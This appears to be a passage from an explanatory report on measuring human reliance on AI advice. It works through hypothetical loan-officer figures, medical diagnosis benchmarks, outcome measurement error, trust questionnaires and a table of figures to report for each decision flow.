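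Another solution is to put the informative case last. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people first dealt with an adviser that was either helpful or of mixed quality. On the final question, the adviser always disagreed with them and argued for the correct answer half the time. One experiment collected 263 such disagreements, one from each decision-maker. The bank could similarly let officers work with the AI at its real error rate, then give them a final file on which it is wrong. It would need many officers, because each would see only one such file.

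### When the AI gets better

Clara follows 86% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice. Suppose the bank replaces its AI, which is right on 80% of files, with one that is right on 95%, and these rates stay the same. The accuracy formula for one-step flows then gives the figures in the second column.

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 86% | 86% |
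| Wrong advice followed | 55% | 55% |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 85% |
| Clara's accuracy with the AI | 78% | 84% |
| Difference from the AI alone | −2 points | −11 points |
| Rejections that corrected an error | 45% | 15% |

Only the first two rows describe how Clara responds to advice, and they have not changed. Yet a manager would conclude from the agreement rate that she relied on the AI more, from her accuracy that she had improved, and from a comparison with the AI that she had become a liability. To match the new AI's accuracy while catching the same share of its errors, she could reject at most 2.4% of its correct advice, but she rejects 14%.

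Officers' real behaviour would probably change after an upgrade, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and officers may notice that the AI is better. The bank should therefore repeat its evaluation after each major upgrade instead of recalculating the old results.

AI systems already far outperform people on some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without those materials scored 22%, and that on more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

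The doctors worked without the AI's advice, so these figures do not measure reliance, but they show how little room a doctor might have to improve on such a system. Suppose the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated. In 100 very hard cases, only the AI would then be right on about 53 and only the doctor on about 6. A doctor who kept her own answer on 4 of those 6 and switched to the AI's on 48 of the 53 would have an RSR of 67% and a RAIR of 91%. Despite these high scores, she and the AI together would get 82 cases right, one fewer than the AI alone.

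The same definition of appropriate reliance applies here, but it now requires the doctor to follow the AI unless she has specific evidence that it is wrong, such as a symptom missing from the record. Disagreeing with the AI is not enough reason to override it. An evaluation should therefore include cases where she has information the AI lacks, and test whether she uses it.

The simulation left out much of what doctors might know. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the benchmark, in which a language model held each patient's information and released it only when the doctor or the AI asked a question or ordered a test. Some disagreements between the doctors and the AI may therefore reflect differences in the evidence they gathered. The comparison also involved individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not measure patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital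 study in which the system talks to patients and physicians assess them independently. It could show how often the system is right when physicians are wrong, and the reverse, but not how physicians respond to the system's advice.

### Is the right answer the right one?

All these calculations assume that the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker was trying to judge. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) call the gap between them "outcome measurement error" in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*. For example, a loan officer may be judging whether someone is creditworthy, while the AI predicts only whether they will default, and a creditworthy borrower can default after a natural disaster.

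Suppose the bank wants to make loans that people can afford. On 4 of the 11 files where Clara rejected correct advice, the AI predicted repayment and the borrower repaid, but only by falling behind on rent. Given the bank's aim, Clara was right to refuse these loans, but the record counts her refusals as errors.

| | Judged by repayment | Judged by affordability |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone right | 80 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
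| Clara with the AI right | 78 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Right advice rejected | 11 of 80 (14%) | 7 of 76 (9%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| RSR | 9 of 12 (75%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

After four files are relabelled, Clara's score goes from two points below the AI's to six points above it. Training her to be less stubborn would teach her to make loans the bank does not want.

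Guerdan and colleagues give examples from courts and child welfare. Young defendants are more likely to be rearrested, so risk tools often rate them high-risk, but judges sometimes release them because they see youth as a reason for leniency. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years, whereas social workers are concerned with the child's immediate safety. In both settings, an evaluator who judged decisions by whether the predicted outcome occurred could count a considered decision as under-reliance.

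Past decisions also distort the records. If an investigation prevented harm to a child, the records show a good outcome for the family, and an AI trained on them may rate similar families as low-risk. A social worker who investigates such a family anyway will seem to be ignoring good advice.

The third source of error is that some outcomes are missing, a problem known as selective labels. A test on old loans with known outcomes leaves out applicants whom earlier officers refused, so its results may not hold for them. Typical laboratory tasks, such as guessing house prices or the nutrients in a meal, avoid most of these problems, so a measure that works well in the laboratory can still mislead a bank.

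A person who overrides the AI may not be pursuing a better goal. An officer could appeal to "creditworthiness" to excuse a prejudice. Guerdan and colleagues call for ways to distinguish disagreement with a prediction from disagreement with the choice of outcome to predict. The bank could ask officers to record which kind of disagreement led them to reject the advice. It could then have experienced colleagues judge a sample of those files without seeing the prediction or the officer's decision, and compare their judgments with another outcome, such as missed rent.

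### What a trust questionnaire adds

A questionnaire can show how people feel about a system they may have to use for years. Spillner and colleagues point out that people may often agree with an AI they consider untrustworthy because they happen to reach the same conclusions. Officers who feel this way may stop looking at the system if they are free to ignore it. The bank should therefore decide whether to measure only the quality of joint decisions or also whether officers accept the system.

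Asking people specific questions can also suggest why they followed advice. *More Isn't Always Better* asked participants whether they felt pressure from the AI, whether it bore responsibility for the outcome, and whether it made deciding less of a burden. Two officers with the same switch rate could give very different answers, and the bank would respond differently to pressure than to workload. However, these answers are people's own accounts of their motives, which may be wrong.

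A confidence rating on each file is more useful for explaining single decisions than a trust score at the end. Eight of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review collected confidence ratings, and five used a Trust in Automation questionnaire. The bank should give its chosen trust scale before and after the trial, keep the scale's original wording, and report the scores separately from reliance.

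### Figures to report for each flow

Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance alone. Readers need both measures, along with the counts behind every percentage and a confidence interval that accounts for repeated answers.

| Flow | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Every flow | Accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and both together; numbers of people, cases and AI errors; the source of the right answers |
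| One-step | Shares of right and wrong advice accepted; how often people without AI gave the same answers as the hidden advice |
| Two-step | The same two shares; number of initial disagreements; switch rate, RAIR and RSR; for numerical estimates, weight of advice and the error before and after |
| On request | How often people asked when their own answer was right and when it was wrong; shares of right and wrong advice accepted after asking |
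| Delegation or sorting | Accuracy of both the person and the AI on the cases handed over and on the cases kept |
| Supervision | Errors stopped, as a share of those the supervisor saw and of all the AI's errors; share of right decisions overturned |
| Many steps | Quality of the finished work; right and wrong output accepted at each step that has a checkable answer; later performance without the AI |
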